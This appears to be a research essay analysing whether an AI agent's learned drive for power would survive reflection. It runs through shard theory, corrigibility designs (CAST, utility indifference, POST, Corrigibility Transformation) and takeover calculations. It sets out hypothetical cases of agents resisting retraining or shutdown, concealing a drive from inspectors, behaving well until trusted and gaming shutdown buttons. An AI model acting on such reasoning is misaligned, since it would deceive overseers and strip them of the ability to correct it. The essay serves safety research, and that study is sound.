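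Chan argues that agentic shards that care about gaining power should end up in charge. But the health shard gained influence over the person's decisions because it was strategic, even though it wasn't about power. An agent's liking for spare processors might be a simple reflex. A more strategic desire to finish jobs quickly could then lead the agent to avoid triggering that reflex by choosing machines with no spare capacity to reserve. The thesis therefore implies that strategic values have the advantage, whatever they are about. A drive for power may still benefit because power is useful in many situations, which gives training many chances to reinforce the drive.

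Chan agrees that agents will probably become more coherent, but is unsure whether one shard will take over or several will merge. If several merge, the drive for power might be only one part of a compromise. The thesis is also hard to test because shard theorists have no precise definition of a shard and no general method for finding one in a neural network.

Shards that are already strong may prevent a new one from gaining influence. *peligrietzer's shortform* gives the example of someone who takes ketamine before studying maths. Even if this is very rewarding, one experience creates only a weak shard. The person also learns what taking ketamine would lead to, and an older, stronger shard may oppose that outcome. A drive for power that appeared late in training might fail for the same reason. One that appeared early might block values that the developers tried to add later.

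A shard's strength could also matter when an agent builds a successor. According to *Value drift threat models*, people seem to have a few very influential shards, such as the impulse to avoid death, and many weak ones, such as the impulse to eat cake. If an agent is similar, the few strong shards may determine what its successor values, and most of the others will be lost.

How many shards would be lost depends on how unequal their influence is. Suppose an agent has 100 shards, with influence proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The five strongest have about 44% of the influence, so the other 95 could outvote them if they agreed. If the proportions are instead 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the top five have about 90%. A drive for power among those five would then be safe, but so would the other four values.

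Even a strong learned drive may not control the agent's reflection. Someone who has eaten pork since childhood may stop within a week of becoming convinced that pigs are conscious, although the new conviction has had little reinforcement. Similarly, an agent that reserves processors every day might still reject its drive to do so when it examines its values. Competition between values protects the drive from being rejected only if the drive also influences how the agent reflects.

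### Wanting power and wanting to remain power-seeking

Suppose an investor wants to be rich for its own sake and also wants to provide for her children. Sellers notice how eager she is and raise their prices. A pill would remove her desire to be rich, but she would still invest for her children and would get better deals. If she wants to be rich, she should take the pill, because it will make her richer. She has a reason to refuse only if she also wants to keep wanting to be rich.

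A drive for power is a desire about the agent's position in the world, and an agent can have it without caring whether it will still value power next year. A desire to remain power-seeking would be an additional value. Similarly, some people value their ambition as part of who they are, but hardly anyone who fears spiders wants to keep the fear.

The additional value would be a preference about the form of the agent's own utility function, which is one of the exceptions Omohundro discusses. The model by Everitt and colleagues excludes such preferences. Designers could instead write a utility function that penalises every self-modification, but they would then lose useful ones, such as a rewrite that makes the agent faster and hardly changes its behaviour.

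*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present one. Such a program could delete its own drive for power if it proved that it would then satisfy its present values, including power, just as well, and that the deletion would save resources it could use.

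So the drive gives an agent a reason to resist its removal only if the agent would have less power without it. In the doubling example, the agent would have just as much power without the drive until the end. It would then spend the 160 units it would otherwise have held on its remaining values, R, raising that spending from 640 units to 800.

The two amounts also match with ten doublings, or if a patient agent has no deadline for spending. If the drive never led the agent to hold anything back, removing it would transfer nothing, and the agent would have no reason to object. A drive for power therefore gives the agent the most reason to resist its removal where it does the most harm to the agent's other values.

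This creates a tension between two of the premises. By premise 2, the drive survives because it rarely conflicts with the remaining values. But a drive that never changes what an ideal agent does gives it no reason to protect the drive, so premise 4 applies best to a drive that does conflict with them. (A short-sighted agent can be different, since its remaining values may also do better with the drive.)

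Whether the loss of 160 units would stop an ideal agent from removing the drive depends on which values it uses when it reflects. Suppose it values each of the 160 held units at 1.5 times a unit spent on R. If it judges by all its values, keeping the drive is worth 880 (640 from units spent on R and 240 from held units) and removing it is worth 800, so it keeps the drive. If it judges by R alone, the power it would lose doesn't count, so it removes the drive unless the change would use up at least 160 units.

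### When someone else makes the change

Suppose engineers offer to remove the drive from the same agent by retraining it. If they could do this perfectly, R would gain 160 units, just as if the agent had removed the drive itself. But retraining might damage other values. If it has a probability p of ruining R completely, the agent can expect 800(1 − p) units for R afterwards, compared with 640 if it refuses. If p is above 20%, the agent has a reason to refuse even if it gives its drive for power no weight.

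An agent might also damage R by changing itself, but it may be able to test the change on a copy first, choose when to make it, and stop if something goes wrong. It also doesn't have to give anyone else control. When engineers try to change the agent, its other values may support the drive, and losing control gives it another reason to resist. Neither has to be true when the agent makes the change itself, so the drive is better protected against outsiders than against the agent's own decision.

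### A drive that other people can see

Outsiders can also give an agent a reason to drop the drive. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that cares only about making paperclips. Its programmers grow afraid of it and consider turning it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably foresee this. It could pretend to change its goal, but they would be too likely to catch it. So it actually changes its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off.

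The change benefits the agent because other people respond to the goal itself, as when the company in the earlier example deletes agents for liking compute. Miller and colleagues argue that this will usually happen only if the agent cares how others treat it and others can see at least part of what it wants.

A drive for power is an obvious thing for an agent's overseers to look for. Suppose the company inspects the agent in the doubling example before the end, and confiscates all its units if it finds the drive. Without the drive, the agent expects 800 units of value. With it, the agent expects 880 if the inspection misses the drive and nothing otherwise. The agent should remove the drive if the chance of discovery is above one in eleven, even if it judges by all its values, including the drive. But if it can hide the drive without giving up much value, it may prefer to do that.

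An agent sometimes benefits when others can see what it wants. Omohundro's example is an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and shows this to an opponent to deter an attack. A visible drive for power might discourage rivals from trying to take the agent's resources, since they would expect it to fight for them even at a loss. This could give the agent a reason to keep the drive, or even to acquire it. But the drive would probably not deter a company that can switch the agent off.

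Miller and colleagues also consider agents in such fierce competition that falling slightly behind could be fatal. They expect these agents to give up most of their original values and end up with nearly the same goals, suited to surviving and influencing one another. Even an agent with a drive for power would be at a disadvantage if it held more in reserve than it needed to survive instead of using the surplus to strengthen its position, just as it would be if it spent the surplus on paperclips.

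An agent far more powerful than everyone else doesn't have to worry about how they treat it, so it has no reason to give up its drive for power to reassure them. The threat of discovery can lead a weak agent to drop the drive, but that threat fades if the agent keeps the drive and gains power.

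## Values that a drive for power does conflict with

Someone who cares about other people's freedom may want enough power to protect it and still object to having power over them, in which case power helps with one thing she cares about and harms another. Premise 1, that power serves nearly every other goal, is about goals taken one at a time, while Premise 2 is about all of an agent's remaining values, R, taken together. A real agent may have a great many such values.

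*Revisiting the shutdown problem* noted that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set. For example, an agent that respects what people want may achieve its goals less well overall if it stays on against their wishes. An argument that most agents would resist shutdown would therefore have to show that staying on helps with most *sets* of goals, and specify how the agent balances goals that conflict, and Premise 2 needs the same support.

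Suppose more power would help with 95 of every 100 goals and hinder the other five. If an agent has one goal, picked at random, there is a 5% chance that power hinders it. If an agent has 20 goals, each picked independently, there is a 64% chance that power hinders at least one. Real values aren't drawn independently, but the example shows that power can help with nearly every goal even though most agents have at least one goal that it hinders. How much this matters depends on how much weight the agent gives that goal.

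### Limits on how to get power

Suppose the compute agent wants more processors from a scheduler that prioritises urgent jobs. The agent could get them at once by falsely calling its job urgent, or wait an hour. If it values honesty more than saving an hour, R favours waiting, but a strong enough liking for processors would lead it to lie.

Honesty doesn't have to be absolute to have this effect. Thorstad, who would not rob a bank for the money, admits that he sometimes compromises his scruples, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a great gain. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* distinguishes absolute values, which rule an option out, from relative ones, which only make it less attractive, and holds that the great majority are relative.

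A relative value can be outweighed if the stakes are high enough. Thorstad describes two ways this could happen with an AI that might disempower humanity. The AI may care too little about the harm, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it may care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm, which he calls rapid swamping.

A drive for power could outweigh honesty because the amount of power on offer can keep growing. Suppose the agent in the doubling example could lie to gain extra units equal to a fifth of its total, and that it dislikes lying as much as it would dislike losing 1,000 units. It would get the extra units too late to spend them, so only the drive gives it a reason to want them. After three doublings the lie would bring it 160 units, so it tells the truth. After ten doublings the lie would bring it 20,480, so it lies, though without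 the drive it would still tell the truth.

Honesty restricts only how the agent gets power, so an honest agent can still look for an honest way. Respect for other people's autonomy can also count against the result. If an agent buys the only company that supplies a town with water, it may have told no lies and broken no laws, but the town now depends on its decisions. It couldn't have avoided that by buying the company in some other way. (A disposition to accept correction can also oppose a drive for power, with complications of its own.)

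### Having enough

An agent that looks after a museum's catalogue might want every object listed and the website running, and need only ten processors to do both. An eleventh would cost more, need maintenance and perhaps attract an auditor. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes goals of this sort, drawing on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, for whom achieving a goal meant keeping many connected variables within desirable limits rather than maximizing one of them.

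In the earlier conflict over spending, R could have used every unit that the drive held back. Here, having more than ten processors would not help the museum agent serve its other values, so a drive for power conflicts with those values as soon as it leads the agent to gather an eleventh.

This assumes that the agent can rely on having the ten processors. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy are dangerous only when an AI's best way to satisfy them is to get around its developers' control. Similarly, if the museum might cancel the agent's budget any day, R gives the agent a reason to build up a reserve. A drive for power would then conflict with R less, because the agent would be gathering processors anyway.

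An agent can have many modest values and still always want more. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a person can get enough oxygen but may never finish improving the world. If she wants both, her preferences as a whole have no limit. The same reasoning applies to an agent with a hundred modest values and one unlimited drive for power.

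How far an agent will go to get more power depends on how strong its drive is. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer this AI more than half of everything to make cooperation more attractive to it than attempting a takeover.

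Now suppose instead that 1% of all resources would fully satisfy the AI's values, that smaller amounts would satisfy them proportionally, and that it would get nothing if its takeover failed. It should accept anything over half a per cent. But if it also has a drive for power that values resources without limit, it will hold out for more:

| Value of owning everything to the drive, compared with fully satisfying the other values | Offer needed to prevent a takeover attempt |
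|---|---|
| No drive | just over 0.5% |
| Equal | about 1% |
| Twice as much | just over 25% |
| Ten times as much | just over 45% |

Suppose people offer the AI 10%. That is ten times what it needs to satisfy its other values, but if its drive is as strong as in either of the last two rows, it will attempt the takeover. There is then an even chance that its other values won't be satisfied at all, so C(A), the loss from keeping the drive, is half of what the AI could have achieved by those values. With the weaker drive in the second row, the AI would still like more but accepts the offer, so C(A) is zero.

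### Not wanting to be domineering

A manager notices that she enjoys having staff ask her for days off. She approves every request promptly, so her enjoyment makes no difference to them, but she doesn't want to be the sort of person who enjoys it.

Like the agent that objected to its own greed, the manager has a reason to drop the enjoyment even though C(A) is zero. An agent with a similar objection might drop a drive for power that it would otherwise tolerate. In the doubling example, the drive lowers R by 160 units, and the agent should tolerate it if removing it would lower R by 300. But if the agent would also give up more than 140 units to avoid being domineering, it should remove the drive.

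The usefulness of power doesn't weaken this objection. The need for someone to approve days off may justify the manager's authority, but not her pleasure in it. She could avoid the conflict by refusing to admit that she enjoys the authority, just as an agent might insist that it keeps reserves only out of prudence. So the objection affects only agents that know their own motives fairly well.

Thorstad thinks most people would find ruling the world rather unappealing, even if they expected to succeed. That could be because they don't want to be domineering, but they might also just dislike the work.

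### Partners who prefer an agent without the drive

The AI that changed its goal so that its programmers wouldn't switch it off was responding to a threat, but the prospect of trade can also lead an agent to change its goals. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) suggest in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that an agent might do this so that it always honours contracts, which could make it easier to strike deals with other agents.

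Suppose a hospital wants an agent to manage its records, and the job would be worth 200 units to R. The hospital inspects each candidate and rejects any it finds to have a drive for power. If the inspection detects the drive with probability q, R loses an expected 160 + 200q units when the agent keeps the drive and 300 units when the agent removes it. The agent should therefore remove the drive if q is above 70%. If the hospital judged candidates only by their past conduct, the agent could keep the drive and behave well until it had the job.

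But an agent that wants a partner's trust doesn't always have to drop its drive for power. The agent that Everitt and colleagues describe gains trust by adding a value, a commitment to its contracts. If the hospital could verify such a commitment and the contract covered all its concerns, the hospital might not mind that the agent also liked power. Dropping the drive has an advantage when the contract's writers can't foresee every way the agent might misuse the records.

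### The chance of success and the alternatives

Whether any of these values conflicts with a drive for power also depends on what the agent can do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a framework for deciding when an AI would have good reason, by its own standards, to seek power its developers didn't intend it to have. The AI compares its best plan for getting the power with its best alternative. It considers its chance of success, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be with the alternative.

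Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million. She would have to lie and steal, and then live in another country under a false identity. If she fails, the police may catch her.

We can use invented numbers to see what a drive would add. Keeping her job is worth 3 to her, and the money is worth 6, after allowing for life on the run. Her dislike of lying and stealing reduces that to 4. Failure is worth −4. If p is her chance of success, the theft is worth 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4. At 50% it is worth 0, so she keeps her job. She should steal only if p is above 87.5%, where the theft is worth more than the job.

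Now suppose she also wants wealth for its own sake, which makes a successful theft worth 4 more. The theft is then worth 12p − 4, so she steals if p is above about 58%.

| Chance of success | Without the desire for wealth | With the desire for wealth | C(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | keeps her job | keeps her job | 0 |
| 60% | keeps her job | steals | 2.2 |
| 80% | keeps her job | steals | 0.6 |
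| 90% | steals | steals | 0 |

The desire harms her other values only when the theft's chance of success is in the middle of the range. If the theft is likely to fail, she doesn't attempt it even with the desire, and if it is nearly certain to succeed, she would attempt it even without the desire. The desire might also make her more cautious, because failure would leave her poorer. If the desire made failure worth −6 instead of −4, she would need a chance of success above about 64% to attempt the theft.

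Making the theft easier no longer removes the conflict if she has a better alternative. Suppose the company gives her more interesting work, so that keeping her job is worth 5. Without the desire for wealth she would never steal, because even a theft certain to succeed would be worth only 4. With the desire, and with failure again worth −4, she steals if p is above 75%. C(A) is then 1 even when success is certain.

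According to Carlsmith, the classic argument that AI will seize power is usually about a system that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system would hardly need to worry about failure, and it could probably find a way to take over that it didn't object to. To choose takeover, it would then only have to prefer having the power to its best alternative. Premise 2 is more likely to be true of such a system, and of Tarsney's agents with near-absolute power in reach, because their remaining values may already favour taking power. But easy success alone doesn't guarantee this, as the example of the employee with the better job shows.

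Carlsmith also notes that societies prevent crime both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. For AI, he calls the first option control and the second motivation control. Option control could make a drive for power more likely to survive reflection. If the company's security made theft hopeless, the employee's desire for wealth would never change what she did, so her other values would give her little reason to get rid of it. But an agent that expected better opportunities later would have to include them in C(A).

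### Finding an exception

An agent whose values conflict with seeking power may still find a way to seek it that those values allow. Suppose each way has a 10% chance of being honest. If only one way is available, an honest agent probably can't use it. If 20 are available and the chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one is honest. The chances are not independent when a value conflicts with the result itself. For example, an agent that objects to controlling a town's water supply will object to every way of gaining that control.

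An agent with a drive for power may also reinterpret the value. The compute agent might decide that "urgent" just means "important to the user", so that calling its job urgent is no longer a lie. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives a reason to doubt that this would be easy. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake doesn't need experience with albino snakes to know that taking it would be stealing. Leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases quite reliably. But the person has no particular desire for the snake, while an agent that badly wants power has a motive to decide that the usual rule doesn't apply.

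If the agent reinterprets honesty, C(A) falls, because by its new standard the agent loses nothing when it mislabels a job. Premise 2 then becomes true of this agent, but only because one of its remaining values has changed to suit the drive. The agent could guard against this by checking each new interpretation against the old one before adopting it.

### Loud and quiet values

An agent may also give up a drive for power because of a value that seems much weaker. Nate Soares gives the example of someone who really enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. She feels the enjoyment more strongly, but either feeling could be the one that remains after she has thought it over. Similarly, an agent that reserves spare processors a hundred times a day might drop both the habit and the liking behind it because it faintly objects to taking what others might need.

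A drive for power may survive a conflict with honesty even if the agent acts on honesty far more often. For example, an agent may refuse to lie thousands of times a day and show a liking for power only once a month. If the value expressed more often doesn't always win, this long record of honesty doesn't guarantee that honesty will prevail when the agent reflects.

Soares also points out that many human values are active only in a narrow range of situations. People probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but they can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about distant people as much as those nearby, or to care less about those nearby.

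An agent might likewise respect the wishes of the user it is talking to but ignore those of ten thousand absent users. Its drive for power will conflict with R much more often if it extends its respect to the absent users, but much of the conflict will disappear if it stops respecting the user it is talking to.

The outcome could also depend on when the agent reflects. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* notes that people eat without restraint when they are hungry and remember that they want to lose weight when they are less hungry. It argues that in an agent with many values, competing concerns usually prevent extreme choices. This argument is based on biology rather than on measurements of AI systems. Even if it applies to AI systems, an agent that has just run out of processors may judge its liking for them more favorably than it would a week later.

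### When premise 2 is true

Premise 2 is most likely to be true of an agent that can always use more resources and doesn't care how it gets them or who loses control as a result. An agent that only wants to make as many scientific discoveries as possible, for example, would mostly gather power anyway. But premise 2 also requires that the agent's drive for power not stop it from eventually using that power for research. If the agent also values honesty, premise 2 can still be true as long as honest ways to gain power work nearly as well as dishonest ones.

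A drive for power conflicts with an agent's other values if those values need only modest resources, the agent has a secure supply of them, and the drive is strong enough to make it risk that supply for more. The drive also conflicts with the agent's values if the agent gives enough weight to other people's freedom and has a real chance of gaining control over them, even if all its other values are open-ended. If an agent objects to being domineering, the drive conflicts with that objection even if the drive never affects what the agent does.

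Suppose an agent cares a great deal about people's freedom but has acquired both a taste for polished stones and a drive to control others. Buying stones uses up some of its money, while the drive leads it to do things it strongly objects to. If reflection removes values mainly because they conflict with others, this agent should drop the drive before the taste for stones.

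## Whether a disposition to accept correction would remove the drive

Suppose the compute agent discovers its liking for spare processors, judges that the liking hardly harms its remaining values, R, and decides to leave it alone. If the agent is also corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for it, it still tells the company's engineers about the liking and lets them train it away if they want to.

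An honest agent gives up a drive for power only if it concludes that the drive conflicts too much with honesty. A corrigible agent can lose the drive without reaching such a conclusion, because the engineers object to it. This can happen even if the agent underestimates C(A), the cost of keeping the drive, or has no other value that the drive conflicts with. The engineers may object because they are worried about people the agent doesn't care about. But they may keep the drive if it helps the agent finish jobs and they see no danger in it.

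*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four things a corrigible agent must do. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it rewrites itself or builds new agents.

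An agent could meet most of this list and still keep a drive for power for years. If nobody asks about its liking for processors, it can answer every question truthfully, allow every change, and never mention it. A test like *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's work to see whether the agent stops, would not reveal the liking. If nobody knows about the drive, the agent has to volunteer that it exists before anyone can remove it.

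The disposition also matters only if the agent could otherwise prevent correction. Soares and colleagues pointed out that programmers could stop the AI systems of 2015 and modify them as they liked. If engineers can find a drive in a system like that, they can remove it whether or not the system is disposed to accept the change.

### Correction as one value among several

The simplest design gives the agent a value for accepting correction and lets it weigh this against everything else. Take the agent from the doubling example that values each unit it holds at the end at 1.5 times a unit spent on R. Judging by all its values, it expects 880 if it keeps its drive for power and 800 if the engineers remove the drive without damaging anything. Now let it also value accepting their correction at 100:

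- After three doublings, accepting is worth 800 + 100 = 900 and resisting is worth 880.
- After ten doublings, accepting is worth 102,400 + 100 = 102,500 and resisting is worth 112,640.

The agent accepts correction while it has little to lose and resists once it has a lot, though its values don't change. The engineers might test the agent after three doublings and conclude that it is safe.

Designers could make the value of accepting correction grow with the stakes. In this example, that value would have to exceed a tenth of the units the agent has at the end. If the agent valued a held unit at 3 instead of 1.5, it would have to exceed two fifths of them. To set the value high enough, the designers would need to know how strong the drive is, and they may not know that the drive exists.

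Programmers could also penalise deception. Soares and colleagues doubt that this would work, because an agent that still wants to mislead its programmers has a reason to look for ways the penalty doesn't cover. If the compute agent loses points for false reports about its processors, it might look for a true but misleading report. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. It would be better to build an agent that never looks for a way around the penalty.

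Caring about people wouldn't necessarily help either. *The Veto Variable* points out that the people who can override an AI are usually a tiny fraction of the people it affects. If an agent cares equally about a million people and ten engineers control its retraining, manipulating the engineers harms only one in 100,000 of the people it cares about. This argument depends on the agent regarding its goals as settled and seeing no benefit in correction. An agent that expects the engineers to catch its mistakes has a reason not to manipulate them.

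### Correction as the only aim

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks developers should not mix corrigibility with other goals. His essay *0. CAST* (2024) calls this approach "Corrigibility as Singular Target", or CAST. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe an AI whose overriding objective is to empower certain people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it. This AI would finish jobs only because its principals wanted them finished.

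If training achieved this exactly, the agent would have no drive for power, since the drive would be a second terminal value. Suppose instead that training only comes close, so that the agent ranks its options by how well they serve its principals' control and uses its liking for processors only to break ties. No number of processors could then outweigh a correction. The agent would have little reason to remove the liking on its own, because a tie-breaker doesn't interfere with its main aim, but the agent would help its principals remove it. If the liking did more than break ties, the agent would be like the one that accepted correction after three doublings and resisted after ten.

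Most goals give an agent a reason to protect them, but Harms hopes that an agent that is almost corrigible will help people make it more so. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay on this idea, compares the hoped-for process to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance beam. Whether this process would remove a drive for power depends on what the agent lets people change. An agent might accept every correction except those that affect its processors, and then years of successful corrections elsewhere would leave the drive unchanged.

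Harms also sees an opposing force, because an agent that learns to be competent may learn to protect itself from interference, which would make it less corrigible. He said in 2024 that he didn't know which force would be stronger, and he has since become more doubtful about the basin picture. For example, a small change to a neural network need not produce a small change in how corrigible it is.

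His attempt to state the aim mathematically failed. The agent was to maximise a measure of its principal's power. Draw two sets of values at random, v and w, and suppose that the principal's real values are w. The measure is

power = E[v(result if she acts on v) − v(result if she acts on w)],

where E is the average over many such draws and v(result) is how good the result is by v. The measure should be high when her choices make a difference to what happens.

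An invented example shows the problem. A principal wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and the drink that v favours is worth 1 and the other 0. An agent that serves whatever she orders scores 1 − 1/2, or 1/2. Now suppose the agent can tell what she really wants. If she orders the drink she doesn't want, it serves her order, and if she orders the drink she wants, it gives her poison, worth −100. The first term then averages −49.5 and the second is always −100, so the agent scores −49.5 − (−100), or 50.5. Since people normally order what they want, a real principal would get poison.

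Harms discovered this kind of failure himself and added warnings to his essays in 2025. The flaw is in the formula, and the aim may still be sound when stated in words. But the flaw leaves CAST without an exact condition that anyone could check an agent against. There was also hardly any practical evidence as of October 2025, when Harms said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially nobody had tested the idea.

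### Making the agent indifferent

Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would give an agent no reason to interfere with a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if they press the button, and it should not prevent them from pressing it or cause them to press it. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too. Apart from these requirements, it should pursue its normal goal.

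Suppose carrying on with the normal goal is worth 10, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. For 1 unit of normal value, which it loses only if it carries on, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. What it prefers depends on the reward for shutting down:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
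|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If carrying on is worth 10 to the agent, it gives up some value to avoid shutdown when the reward for shutting down is 2, and to bring shutdown about when the reward is 20. When the reward is also 10, it leaves the button alone. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that an agent will give up some value to prevent a press if the reward is low enough and to cause one if the reward is high enough.

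A hidden drive for power upsets this balance. If the agent also likes the processors it would hold while carrying on, and this adds 5 to the value of carrying on, then with a reward of 10 it gets 12.5 by leaving the button alone and 13.6 by making a press unlikely. The designers' reward was right for the goal they knew about but did not account for the drive.

A method known as utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically. If the normal goal has utility U_N and shutting down has utility U_S, the agent receives U_S plus a correction f when the programmers press the button, where

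f = E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if somebody presses].

Both outcomes then have the same expected value whatever the agent does first, so it won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. Arbital's *Utility indifference* states the idea for any switch between two utility functions. If the first includes a drive for power and the second doesn't, flipping the switch removes the drive. But U_N has to include everything the agent wants. If the designers calculate f from a goal they wrote down, and training added a drive they don't know about, f is too small by whatever the drive adds.

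Even a perfectly calculated f has two known problems. The first is that the agent won't give up anything to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software to manage its spare processors, and making that software obey the button would take a minute. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't spend the minute, however bad it would be for the software to keep running after a shutdown. An agent with a drive for power may write a lot of such software. A version of the method by their co-author Stuart Armstrong avoids this problem but leaves the second, which is that the agent acts as if it had false beliefs and so may accept bad gambles.

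Second, the agent plans as though nobody will press the button, so it can raise the score it expects by arranging for the button to be pressed after a bad outcome. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so it expects 10. An agent with a drive for power could do this on a larger scale. If it were offered either a safe 800 units or a 1% chance of 10,000, it would take the gamble and arrange for someone to shut it down if it lost.

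*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a newer construction, in which the agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if the agent could prevent all changes to its goal without giving up any reward. It then picks the action with the highest prediction, considering one step at a time. Since it already evaluates its actions as if it were safe from changes, it gains nothing by giving up reward to prevent them. Hudson reports that this led to corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models that received the goal through their prompts.

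The transformation works on the goal that designers give the agent, so it might not affect a drive that training added separately. Hudson's goals also discourage an agent from deliberately modifying itself. If the compute agent had such a goal, it might leave its liking for processors in place until the engineers dealt with it, even if it agreed that the liking was harmful.

### No preference about when to stop

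*Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains the philosopher Elliott Thornley's finding that agents whose preferences meet several standard conditions will often want to prevent their own shutdown. Thornley's proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), drops the condition that an agent can rank every pair of options.

Thornley wants to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent may prefer finding ten errors in a month to finding five in a month, but it has no preference between finding five errors in one month and ten in two.

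Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent between all trajectories of different lengths, it would rate five errors in one month equal to seven in two months, and seven in two months equal to ten in one month. It would then have to rate five and ten errors in one month as equal, and would no longer care about its work. An agent that has no preference in the first two comparisons can still prefer five errors in one month to ten, because lacking a preference isn't transitive.

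According to *Towards shutdownable agents*, POST and some further conditions imply that an agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley proves a stronger result, that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose the company will shut an agent down after one month or after two, with equal probability. The agent will have 100 units if it runs for one month and 400 if it runs for two. It can spend 10 units to tamper with the button, which makes the longer run 95% likely. An ordinary agent tampers because this raises its expected total from 250 units to 375. Thornley's agent leaves the button alone because tampering would leave it with 90 units instead of 100 in the short run and 390 instead of 400 in the long one.

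A strong drive for power needn't change this. Even if the agent wants its units ten times as much, it still loses by tampering at either length. So designers don't need to know how strong the drive is, though they do when they compensate an agent for shutting down. But they must make sure the drive fits the pattern. A desire to have many processors by the end of the month fits it, but a desire to have them for as long as possible compares trajectories of different lengths, which POST forbids. If training accidentally produced the second desire, the agent would not satisfy POST.

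The condition also does not remove the drive. Among trajectories of the same length, the agent still prefers those with more power. If the engineers retrain it without shutting it down, the trajectory's length stays the same and the agent may resist. They could shut it down first, then retrain it, but they would still have to know what to look for.

Acquiring resources can also make an agent harder to shut down without the agent giving up anything it values. Suppose an outside supplier rents out processors that are 5% cheaper and that the company can't switch off. An agent that values processors will choose this supplier because it gets more of them, whenever its run ends. The lower chance of shutdown doesn't affect its decision. The argument that such agents won't resist shutdown applies only when resisting would require them to give up something they value, so it doesn't rule out this choice.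 Such an agent also might not spend anything on repairing a broken shutdown button, since the chance of shutdown doesn't affect its choices, unless its designers also taught it to value repairs.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the AI company Anthropic treats accepting correction as more than one value among many, but not as the only aim. Anthropic describes many values, including honesty and care for others, but asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight at the present stage of AI development. Claude may disagree with an instruction and refuse to take part, but it should not use deception, sabotage or escape to avoid correction, retraining or shutdown. Anthropic's reason is that its training is imperfect and may leave a model with mistaken values that the model doesn't notice.

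Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid seeking power in unauthorised ways, refuse power it shouldn't have, and be open with the people responsible for it about its reasoning and motives. A model that did all this would disclose a drive for power if it found one. But because the constitution prohibits only unauthorised power-seeking, an agent could still act on such a drive by getting permission first. The compute agent could request each extra processor, give a plausible reason, and receive permission every time.

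The document states what Anthropic wants and is not evidence that any Claude model has these dispositions. In it, Anthropic also asks Claude to keep prioritizing oversight even when its other values seem to count against doing so. By Harms's reasoning, combining this priority with other values is risky, because correction may threaten something else the model cares about. Anthropic could reply that good values are a second safeguard in case the disposition to accept correction fails. Both may be right, in which case the combination helps if the other values are good but does harm if one of them is a drive for power.

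### When the agent examines the disposition

An agent that reflects on its values can also reflect on its willingness to accept correction. Suppose the agent in the doubling example knows that the engineers will remove its drive for power if it discloses the drive. It evaluates its disposition to accept correction using only its other values, which include the drive. By those values, it expects 800 units if it keeps the disposition and 880 if it drops the disposition and stays silent. If dropping the disposition uses up less than 80 units, the agent has a reason to drop it.

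But suppose the agent examined the drive first, disclosed it, and let the engineers remove it. When it later examined the disposition, it would expect 800 by its other values whether it kept the disposition or dropped it, so it would have no reason to drop it. The same two values, at the same strengths, can therefore produce opposite results depending on which one the agent examines first.

The disposition could survive if it governed what the agent does while reflecting. The fourth item on Soares and colleagues' list is that a corrigible agent preserves people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself. The agent would have to ask the engineers before dropping its willingness to accept correction, and they would refuse. So the agent may ignore the disposition when it compares the two futures, as long as it follows the disposition when deciding what to do about the comparison. According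 to a reader's review of Harms's essay, CAST's main advantage is that an agent with no competing goals has no reason to reject corrigibility, so the comparison never favors dropping it.

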